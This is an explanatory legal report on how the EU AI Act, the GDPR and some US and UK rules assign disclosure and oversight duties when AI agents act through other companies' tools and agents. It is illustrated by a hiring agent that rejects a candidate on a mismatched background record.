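# Transparency and human oversight when AI agents act through other companies' tools and agents

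## What is a multi-party action chain, and who takes part in it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. For example, an agent can look up flights, choose one, pay for it and enter it in a calendar. To do this, it has to use an airline's booking system, a card processor and a calendar service, all run by other organisations. An action chain is the sequence of tool calls, messages and hand-overs that carries out the task. The chain is multi-party when several organisations run parts of it. Some of these parties have no contract with one another and may not know that the others exist.

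### How an agent acts through other organisations

People use the word "agent" loosely, and published definitions differ on borderline cases. The European Commission's Q&A page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, requires only that an agent can take in input from its environment and execute actions that may affect that environment. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five characteristics. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something outside itself (by sending an email or editing a database, for example), and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider tool calling the critical difference from a language model on its own. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, excludes software that only retrieves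 information, which it classes as an assistant. Under its definition in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must use the information in a loop of planning and acting.

A tool is software outside the model that an agent can call, such as a database, a payment service or a web browser. The organisation that runs it is the tool operator. The language model inside an agent only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a structured request that names the tool and gives the details it needs, such as a person's name and date of birth. The software around the model sends this request to the tool operator and adds the answer to the model's input as text, which the model uses to generate the next step. Unless the developer has built in a check, nothing in this loop tests whether the answer is right, so the agent will plan from a false record just as it would from a true one.

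Agents can also delegate work to other agents. Delegation means passing on a task, with some of the authority to perform it. A principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) can delegate to an agent, and an agent can delegate to another agent, which is then called a sub-agent. The DRCF gives the example of a travel system in which a supervisor agent waits for accommodation-booking agents to finish before it hands tasks to flight-booking agents. To the supervisor, a sub-agent may look much like a tool, because it sends a request and gets back an answer in both cases. A company that orders a search from an outside service may therefore be getting a simple database query or another company's agent, which calls further tools of its own.

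Two open protocols have made such connections easy to set up. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to find out what a tool does and call it. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, lets an agent publish a description of its abilities so that other agents, including ones from other companies, can send it tasks and messages.

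### The example of a rejected job applicant

An employer uses a software vendor's hiring agent to fill a post. The vendor built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. The agent reads the applications, asks an outside service to run background checks on promising candidates, and arranges interviews. One candidate uses her own assistant agent, so the two agents exchange messages to find a time. Her assistant acts for a different principal, so it is not a sub-agent of the hiring agent. The background-check service then returns the record of a different person with the candidate's name. The hiring agent treats the record as hers and emails her a rejection that no recruiter has read.

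Most of these steps are ordinary. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails, using applicant-tracking, calendar and email software from other suppliers. The example goes further because the agent sends the rejection by itself and the candidate has an agent too. In March 2026 the DRCF still described most agents in use as closely supervised and limited to a few steps, so the example is towards the autonomous end of current practice.

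What each party can see and control depends on its contracts and on who hosts which software. A typical arrangement would look like this.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The job criteria, and whatever the agent reports to its recruiters | Whether to use the agent, for which posts, and which actions need a recruiter's approval | Deployer |
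| Vendor of the hiring agent | The agent's design, and its logs if the vendor hosts it | The agent's instructions, its tools and its default settings | Provider of an AI system |
| Model provider | Text that passes through the model, if it hosts the model | The model's training and terms of use | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Background-check service | The query and its own records | How it matches names to records, and what it sends back | Depends on whether it uses AI |
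| Candidate | Her application, her assistant's messages and the rejection | Her application and her instructions to the assistant | Affected person |
| Provider of the candidate's assistant | The assistant's messages, if it hosts the assistant | The assistant's design | Provider of a second AI system |
| Person with the same name | Nothing | Nothing | Affected person |

The facts that would have exposed the mistake are spread across the parties. The service can find out that it matched the record on a name alone, but it does not know that the employer's agent will reject someone because of it. The employer knows what is at stake for the candidate but has not seen how weak the match was. The candidate could have cleared the matter up in a minute if anyone had told her about the record. The person with the same name is also affected, because a company he never applied to now holds his record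 and has attached it to someone else.

### The parties' roles in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it assigns most of its duties by role. A law firm's marked-up copy, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The vendor is therefore the provider of the hiring agent even though it did not make the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on a third party's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system, and that two companies may owe different duties for them. These duties also apply to a company established outside the EU if it places its product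 on the EU market.

A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The employer fits this description even if the vendor hosts and maintains everything. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, which covers transparency, tie deployer status to responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. Technical control is not necessary, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). Under the same guidelines, a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. By the same reasoning, an employer that handed the whole search to a recruitment firm might not be the deployer of that firm's agent, though this is an inference from advertising to hiring.

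The candidate also uses an agent, but unlike the employer, she is probably not a deployer. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, which seems to include looking for a job. A freelancer who used the same assistant to win contracts would be harder to classify. In either case, the company that sells the assistant is still a provider.

A background-check service that answers an agent's tool call with an ordinary database search is not an "operator" under the Act, which uses that term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Article 25 does cover some suppliers of tools for high-risk systems, however, and data protection law applies to the personal data in any case. The service's position under the Act changes if it uses AI to produce its result. The European Commission's worked examples include a system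 for background checks on applicants that combines official records, employment history and online information into a risk score or a category such as "high risk". DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the Commission's draft included recruitment-related background checks among its high-risk examples. Two services that return the same wrong answer could therefore have different duties, and the hiring agent might have no way to tell them apart.

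The hiring agent's own classification is much clearer. The Act classes systems as high-risk, and applies its strictest duties to them, when they are in a use it lists as high-risk, and point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment. The Act allows exceptions for some systems in the listed uses, but the European Commission ruled them out for another recruitment system because its recommendations directly affected which candidates reached employers. An agent that sends rejections has an even more direct effect. The agent would remain high-risk even if a recruiter signed the email, because DLA Piper reads the draft to mean that tools that materially influence access to jobs are generally high-risk even where a human recruiter makes the final decision.

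### A law that covers agents without defining them

The Act doesn't define an AI agent. Nannini and colleagues think legislators left the term out deliberately, so that they could regulate AI systems without rewriting the law whenever designs changed. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents. It requires a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that reads applications and sends emails does all of this. Browne, Capel and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Double Agents*, a paper for a federation of European data protection associations. So does the European Commission, which adds that the rules on general-purpose models apply to the models inside agents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine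 whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the model provider.

The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also bears on chains, because it covers misuse that may result from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". A 2026 amendment added the term "Agentic AI" in a new annex that sorts AI systems into types for the bodies that certify them, but the annex does not explain the term.

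So there is little serious doubt that the Act covers agents. It is much less certain how its duties work when an agent acts through several companies, and the European Commission calls its own regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". A newer proposal takes the opposite approach to definition. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 would define an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts. It concerns consumers, so it would not cover the employer's hiring agent, but it might cover the candidate's assistant if the assistant could also make purchases or sign contracts for her.

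### Which duties apply now

The Act's duties start on different dates, and the EU moved some of them only days before they were due. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, kept the general date of application at 2 August 2026. Article 50, which requires disclosure of certain AI interactions and AI-made content, has applied since that day. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to meet its requirement to mark AI-made content in machine-readable form.

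The core rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, were also due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council gave as their reason for the delay that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

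In the hiring example, a rejection sent today is therefore subject to data protection law and, where its terms apply, Article 50, but not yet to the Act's high-risk duties. If the vendor lawfully puts the first unit of its agent on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep supplying that type and model to private employers after that date without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Vendors tend to update agents often, and switching to a new underlying model seems likely to count as a significant change, but the amendment does not settle this.

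### Where the difficulties lie

The candidate receives an email and may assume that a recruiter wrote it. She does not know that software rejected her, or that it relied on a record from a company she has never heard of. The man with the same name hears nothing. A duty to inform the people who deal directly with an agent could leave him out, and the candidate could learn only that she was dealing with AI when she needs to know that the record was wrong.

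Nobody at the employer saw the step that mattered either. A recruiter could have read this email, but employers use agents so that recruiters do not have to read everything. Browne and colleagues argue that agents may make more small decisions a minute than a human overseer could follow, and may call a tool they have not used before because it appears more efficient. Their argument is based on how agents work, not on measurements of overseers, but it suggests that even where the law requires a person to be in charge, an agent can do long stretches of work that nobody has looked at.

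It is no easier to decide who is to blame. The service matched on a name, the vendor let its agent act on the match without confirming identity, and the employer allowed rejections to go out unread. The model provider could say that its model followed the vendor's instructions. Each of them could have prevented the harm, and each can point to another that could have too. The DRCF warns that limited transparency and cascading errors can make responsibility harder to establish in multi-agent systems, but insists that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. The candidate would still have to find out which organisation to complain to.

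## Who must tell people that an agent is acting, and for whom?

Article 50(1) of the AI Act is the main EU rule on telling people that they are dealing with AI. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told this. In the hiring example, the duty falls on the vendor of the hiring agent, not the employer. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office enforces the rule only where one company supplies both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The vendor built its agent on another company's model, so it would normally answer to a national authority.

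Article 50(1) is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's non-binding Article 50 guidelines. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) dates from 20 July and left formal adoption until translations were ready. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, and the passages that Jones Walker quotes from it, including the one on agents, match the July wording. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators will probably start from the guidelines. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, already gives companies the same four conditions as the guidelines for recognising an interactive AI system.

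### The four conditions

Those conditions come from paragraph 30 of the guidelines, whose July text is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). All four must hold: there must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The first condition makes little difference here because it excludes traditional out-of-office replies and messages that follow fixed rules, and a hiring agent built on a language model is neither.

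The European Commission takes "intended to interact" to mean that the system is capable of a two-way exchange, in which a person supplies some input and the system responds to it in context. One question and one answer are enough, the system may start the exchange, and email counts. A vendor might still argue that a rejection from a no-reply address is only a notice, since the Commission's guidelines exclude backend decision-support systems whose users see the output but cannot interact with the system. The argument looks weak for an agent that also arranges interviews. The candidate's application is an input, and the rejection is a response to it. The guidelines also give an AI label at the top of an agent-generated email as an example of proper disclosure.

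An interaction is direct when the system itself communicates with the person. If a customer service worker uses AI to help write replies, the customer is dealing with the worker, and Article 50(1) does not apply. The employer could therefore avoid the rule by having a recruiter review and send each rejection. Giving recruiters the chance to step in would not be enough, because the European Commission exempts AI-written messages only if people properly review them and send them as the main correspondents. A recruiter who approves two hundred drafts with one click would have trouble meeting that standard. For a separate rule on published text, the Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and a regulator could well apply that definition here.

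The rule covers professional users and people who represent a company, as well as consumers. A recruiter who receives a message from the candidate's assistant therefore has the same claim to know what sent it as the candidate would have. The guidelines exclude backend calls between AI systems, including agents, when the outputs are not meant to reach a person. This excludes the hiring agent's query to the background-check service if the service uses AI. If the service is an ordinary database, the rule still doesn't apply, because there is no person at the other end.

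Where the duty applies, the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The European Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in terms and conditions, a machine-readable mark that people cannot see, or a vague word such as "assistant". An agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks. One prominent notice is usually enough, so if the agent labelled the email acknowledging the candidate's application, the vendor might not have to label the rejection weeks later. However, the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. Recruitment is not among the examples, but the list is open, and losing a job opportunity seems at least as serious as many complaints.

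### When the interaction is obvious

Providers need not tell people that they are dealing with AI when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission takes this standard from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then considers how much an average member of that group would notice. It must expect less awareness if the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The provider must show that the exception applies, and the Commission limits it to cases where almost no doubt remains. People's general awareness that chatbots and agents exist does not make it obvious that a particular system is AI.

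The result of this test differs for the recruiter and the candidate. A trained recruiter who opens the employer's internal AI assistant knows it is an AI, and the guidelines give internal assistants for trained HR staff as an example of obviousness. The candidate sees an email with the employer's name on it. Employers sent such emails long before AI could write them, and the wording of a polite rejection doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. The vendor therefore could not rely on the exception for her.

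### Naming the person the agent acts for

Paragraph 31 applies these conditions to agents. Agents come under Article 50(1) if they can interact with the people who instruct them, or with others while carrying out a task such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. The European Commission says they must then disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". So the hiring agent must tell the candidate that it is AI and acts for the employer, and her assistant must tell a recruiter that it is AI and acts for her. This holds even though she uses the assistant privately, because the duty falls on its provider.

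The rule also covers agents in complex multi-agent systems. If the hiring agent handed interview scheduling to another company's sub-agent, and the sub-agent wrote to the candidate, she should learn that an agent was writing to her, and for whom. The Commission accepts that a provider cannot always reliably tell before release whether an agent will deal directly with people. In that case, the provider must build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to disclose itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This comes close to disclosure by default, because an agent that writes to an email address often cannot tell whether a person or another agent will read the message.

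Agents should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. The European Commission counts relying on another AI system's output as one of these steps. Disclosure at that step might have prompted a recruiter to look at an AI-generated background score. It would not help if an ordinary database returned the same wrong record.

The duty to name the principal has a weak basis in the statute. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines add the principal's identity, citing the need for transparency about delegated authority and about who is accountable for the consequences, but their paragraph on the substance of the notice mentions only that the counterpart is artificial. The law firm Travers Smith presents the principal's identity as part of the provider's duty. Jones Walker describes the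 requirement as "less a transparency rule than an accountability rule", because it matters more to know who is bound by a negotiating agent's promises than to know that the agent is software. That is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't show that the legislature enacted it. A better argument is that Article 50 aims to reduce impersonation and deception, and an agent that discloses that it is AI but conceals its principal can still deceive people. Even so, a provider fined only for failing to name the principal would have a respectable defence, at least until the Court of Justice rules on the point.

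The duty also falls on a company that does not know who the principal is. A vendor may sell the same agent to hundreds of employers, and only each employer knows which subsidiary or client it is hiring for. The guidelines make the provider, here the vendor, responsible for informing people throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. The vendor can add a field for the principal's name and block outgoing messages until the employer fills it in, but it has no easy way to check that the entry is true, and Article 50(1) places no matching duty on the employer. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will require employers to follow the provider's instructions when they use a high-risk system, which should help. Some recruitment firms also advertise posts for clients who wish to stay anonymous. If the firm runs the agent, the principal could be the firm or its client, and paragraph 31 does not settle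 which one the agent must name.

### People whom an agent affects but never contacts

Article 50(1) applies only to people an agent's output is meant to reach, but an agent can also affect people it never contacts. Suppose an agent asks an airline's system to cancel a passenger's booking. If the request passes between machines and no output is meant for her, Article 50(1) gives her no right to be told about it, even though she loses her seat. The same applies to the man who shares the candidate's name, because no output is meant for him.

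Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, before the guidelines came out, start from the people an agent affects. They list transparency across multi-party action chains among the compliance problems specific to agents. They also consider the provider's basic task to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. If the duty to disclose followed that inventory, it would extend to everyone the agent's actions affect, including the passenger and the man with the same name. Such a rule would match the way agents cause harm better than the guidelines do. But it is hard to find in Article 50(1), which covers systems intended to interact "directly" with people, and it could produce many notices about trivial steps. The narrower reading therefore seems right as an interpretation of the Act, and it leaves the passenger to rely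 on other laws.

Another wide reading relies on Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that an agent's web requests, such as online payments, and its actions in a browser plausibly count as outputs and so need labels. Developers could put the labels in metadata, and others should be able to verify who created a label and whether anyone has tampered with it. Websites could then tell an agent's activity from a person's. The paper predates the final guidelines, and the European Commission has since placed outputs that pass only between machines, with no exposure to humans, outside Article 50(2). An agent's product review would presumably still need a label, because people read it.

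### Other duties that fill part of the gap

For content that people do see, the marking duty now covers older systems too, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes. The hiring agent's emails should therefore carry a mark, as far as that is technically feasible for short text. The candidate cannot see the mark, so it would be more useful to an investigator with a detection tool. Article 50(4) requires visible labels on AI-written text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover a personal rejection.

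Article 26(11) is more useful to her because it puts a duty on the deployer. An employer that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to its use. This applies even if a recruiter takes the final decision and signs the email, so it covers cases that the word "directly" excludes from Article 50(1). Under the Act's recitals, the notice should also describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. The European Commission allows a company to give this notice and the Article 50 notice in one message.

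Like the other high-risk duties for recruitment, this duty starts only on 2 December 2027. Some candidates may wait longer, because the Act exempts "operators" of unchanged systems first marketed before that date. That term includes deployers, so the exemption appears to cover employers as well as vendors.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes the amendment as a deferral of the high-risk obligations, and Article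 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the right may have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it would be odd for people to have a right to explanations of high-risk systems more than a year before companies have to meet the main duties for those systems.

Until the high-risk duties start, the candidate's most useful rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. She has these rights whether or not she interacted with the agent. The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which for her application is the employer. Under Article 13, when the employer collects data from her, it must tell her who it is, why it will use the data, and whether it makes significant decisions by automated means alone. If it obtains data about her from elsewhere, Article 14 requires it to tell her the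 kinds of data and their source within a month at the latest. It can provide much of this information in advance in a privacy notice on the application page. She may therefore know that a background-check service exists without knowing what it reported about her.

To find out, she has to ask. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data that the employer holds about her and to any available information about their source. The employer has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. The false record should count as data about her because the employer attached it to her application, but it may have to black out details that would expose the other man. If software alone made the decision, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

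The Court of Justice explained that phrase in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets has to submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

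An answer of that kind could expose the mistake in the candidate's case. If the employer told her that the agent would have invited her to an interview without the record, she could reply that the record belonged to someone else. The case is also relevant to chains because the duty fell on the credit agency that produced the assessment, although the phone company turned the customer away. The duty applied to the agency because the Court had held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a score can itself be the automated decision if its recipient draws strongly on it. A background-check service that issues a risk score might be in the same position. A service that only returns a record probably would not be, and the candidate would have to get her explanation from the employer.

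The man with the same name also has rights, but he is unlikely to be able to use them. The employer obtained his data without his knowledge, so in principle it should inform him under Article 14, but it believes the record is the candidate's. He has no reason to ask the background-check service who received his data, although the service would normally have to name the employer if he did. The Court held in the *Österreichische Post* case in 2023 that people are entitled to know the actual recipients where the company can identify them.

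### Disclosure rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

US state laws tend to target particular uses of AI. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Jones Walker points to two newer laws: California's AI Transparency Act, which concerns AI-made images, video and audio, and New York's disclosure rule for synthetic performers in advertising. None of these would cover a rejection email. Illinois law is closer to Article 26(11) and took effect earlier. Since 1 January 2026, it has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring and certain other employment decisions.

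The American rule that would help the candidate most is in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that is not about AI. An employer that intends to reject someone because of an outside agency's background report must first give that person a copy. She would have seen the other man's record while there was still time to object. Article 50 would only have told her that she was dealing with AI, and she would have had no particular reason to make a GDPR access request before she received the rejection.

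The UK relies mainly on existing consumer and data protection law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a joint statement in which the DRCF's members ask businesses to consider how consumers will know when an agent is acting for them, and how to disclose commercial interests that influence its recommendations. The regulators say that consumer law applies to AI products, which protects people who use or buy from an agent. A job applicant buys nothing from the employer, so she would have to turn to data protection law. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), an executive director of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, writes that an agent's actions may involve a third party's personal information. The office plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

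The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act also focuses on the agent's own user. William Fry reports that a shopping agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, and any conflict of interest involving the merchant. The proposal would also relax duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated. This would avoid notices that nobody reads, but it reflects the same assumption as the Article 50 guidelines, that people need less information when machines deal with each other.

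### What the rejected candidate must be told

Suppose an EU employer's agent sends the rejection in December 2026. Unless the candidate asks, no rule described here clearly requires anyone to tell her that this particular record determined the outcome.

| What she must learn | Who must tell her | When | Legal basis | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is dealing with an AI system | The vendor, through the agent's design | By the first interaction | AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
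| The agent acts for the employer | The vendor, using a name that the employer supplies | By the first interaction | Article 50 guidelines, paragraph 31; not in the Act's text | 2 August 2026, on the Commission's reading |
| Who uses her data and why, and whether software alone makes the decision | The employer | When it collects her data | GDPR, Article 13 | 25 May 2018 |
| What kinds of data came from elsewhere, and their source | The employer | Within a month of obtaining them | GDPR, Article 14 | 25 May 2018 |
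| What the record contains and, if software alone decided, how it reached the result | The employer | Normally within a month of her request | GDPR, Article 15, and C-203/22 | 25 May 2018 |
| She is subject to a high-risk AI system | The employer | The Act sets no precise moment | AI Act, Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
| The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The employer | On request | AI Act, Article 86 | Unsettled: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |

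## What must the companies in a chain tell one another?

An employer can tell a rejected candidate only what it knows. For the employer in the hiring example to know that the background-check service matches on names alone, the service would have to tell the hiring agent's vendor, and the vendor would have to tell the employer. The AI Act has a rule for each of these steps and another for the company that supplies the model. These rules mostly concern documents and agreements that companies prepare before anyone uses the agent. The employer could learn from such documents and agreements that the service tends to match on names alone, but not that it did so for this candidate.

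### From the model provider to the vendor

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These companies must be able to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy
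- its architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- how it can interact with outside hardware or software
- the type and origin of its training data.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) counts model cards, which describe a model, and system cards, which describe a whole product, among the documents that connect companies along the chain.

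The vendor can use this information to choose a model and connect it to tools. It learns less about how the model behaves with those tools, because Annex XII does not list test results and the model provider does not know which services the vendor will connect. The vendor has to test for itself whether the model treats a name-only match as proof of identity. If the vendor trains the model further on its own data, it can become the provider of a modified model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this happens only when the change is material, and the vendor then has to document only its own changes.

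### From the vendor to the employer

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the measures for human oversight, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also help deployers interpret the output and, where relevant, explain how to collect the system's logs. For recruitment systems, this duty starts on 2 December 2027.

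Good instructions for the hiring agent would warn the employer that the agent may act on a background record without confirming whose it is. The employer could then require a recruiter to check every adverse record. But the vendor can give this warning only if it has tested the service or the service has explained how it matches records to people.

### From the tool operator to the vendor

Article 25(4) is meant to supply that explanation. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process is "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The earlier wording, on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* page, does not include the word "model".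 Like Article 13, Article 25(4) does not yet apply to recruitment systems.

The requirement for an agreement also covers suppliers that don't use AI. A background-check service that runs an ordinary database still supplies a service, so it would need an agreement with the vendor. That agreement could require the service to state which details it compares and how often it returns the wrong person, and to mark each result as a strong or weak match. The vendor could then program its agent to stop at weak matches. Of the Act's provisions, this requirement comes closest to preventing the candidate's rejection.

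The paragraph exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A vendor that builds an open-source name-matching library into its agent therefore cannot demand help from the volunteers who wrote it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open model may owe no documentation under Article 53(1)(b) but still need a written agreement with a hiring vendor it does not know.

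The Act gives little detail on how much a supplier must disclose. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues that a provider's request for information is legitimate only if the provider needs it to meet a specific duty. He also suggests that providers should be able to ask for more when an input has more influence on the system's risks. By that standard, the vendor could ask the background-check service for a lot of information, because a single record can end an application.

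Suppliers may consider their error rates commercially sensitive. Schnurr proposes that they publish general information, share sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. He acknowledges that a supplier that informed only a regulator might not meet its duty under Article 25(4), which makes it answerable to the provider.

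The background-check service may also buy its records from another company. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers, and read literally, it could require the vendor to find and sign a separate agreement with every company further back. Schnurr prefers that each company collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. This is far more practical because companies can add the duty to contracts they already have, but the vendor then depends on the service to ask its data supplier the right questions. Schnurr accepts that the Act barely addresses contracts further up the chain and wants regulators to issue guidance.

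### How a company can become a provider

These duties depend on who the provider is, and that can change after a product is on sale. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
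- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that sold the vendor's agent to its subsidiaries under its own brand would be in the first situation, and one that told a general office assistant to rank job applicants would be in the third.

The second situation is harder to recognise in an agent. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose the employer connects a new background-check service to the vendor's agent. If the vendor assessed the agent for use with any service that meets certain conditions, and the new one meets them, the change is probably not a substantial modification. If the vendor assessed it with one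 named service, the employer may have become the provider. An agent may also start to use tools differently without anyone changing a setting. Nannini and colleagues describe telling expected adaptation from substantial modification as a compliance problem specific to agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

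When another company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status for that system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment made this duty under Article 25(2) more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a ban would take on all of a provider's duties but have no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it would need to meet them.

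That exception gives vendors a reason to write "not for recruitment" into their terms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that may not be enough, because a system's intended purpose also depends on the provider's advertising, sales material and technical documentation. If the terms exclude recruitment but the website shows the assistant sorting CVs, the assistant can still be high-risk, and its maker is then the provider from the start. The same applies if a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The guidelines were a consultation draft in May 2026 and are not binding, but they closely follow the Act's definition of intended purpose.

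### One system or four

Suppose the hiring agent hands CV screening, background checks and interview scheduling to three sub-agents. The Act exempts some systems in high-risk areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, and a scheduling agent seems to qualify. If regulators assessed each agent separately, a vendor could split a hiring system into small parts and claim the exemption for several of them.

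The European Commission's draft would prevent this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents together if they coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, adds that a system cannot use the exemptions if it is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The hiring agent and its three sub-agents would therefore be classified as one high-risk system.

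They can still be four AI systems with four providers. Article 25(4) expressly allows for one company's AI system to be part of another company's high-risk system. If three outside companies sell the sub-agents, each remains the provider of its own product and may have its own Article 50 duties. The hiring vendor is the provider of the whole system and needs a written agreement with all three. It also has to assess the whole system because, as Schnurr points out, sub-agents can together produce behaviour that their models do not show alone. Even with good documentation for each sub-agent, the vendor would not know what happens when the screening agent receives a wrong record from the checking agent.

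The most difficult case is when no company sells the combined system because an employer buys the agents separately and connects them itself, through a protocol such as Agent2Agent. The employer would then probably be the provider, because it would have developed the combined system and put it into service under its own name. Many employers would not expect a few hours of configuration to make them providers.

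### The roles of tool operators under the GDPR

Data protection law has its own roles, which apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. The employer is the controller of the candidate's application. A processor handles data for a controller, under a contract and on the controller's instructions. Companies that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, and a person can exercise her rights against any of them.

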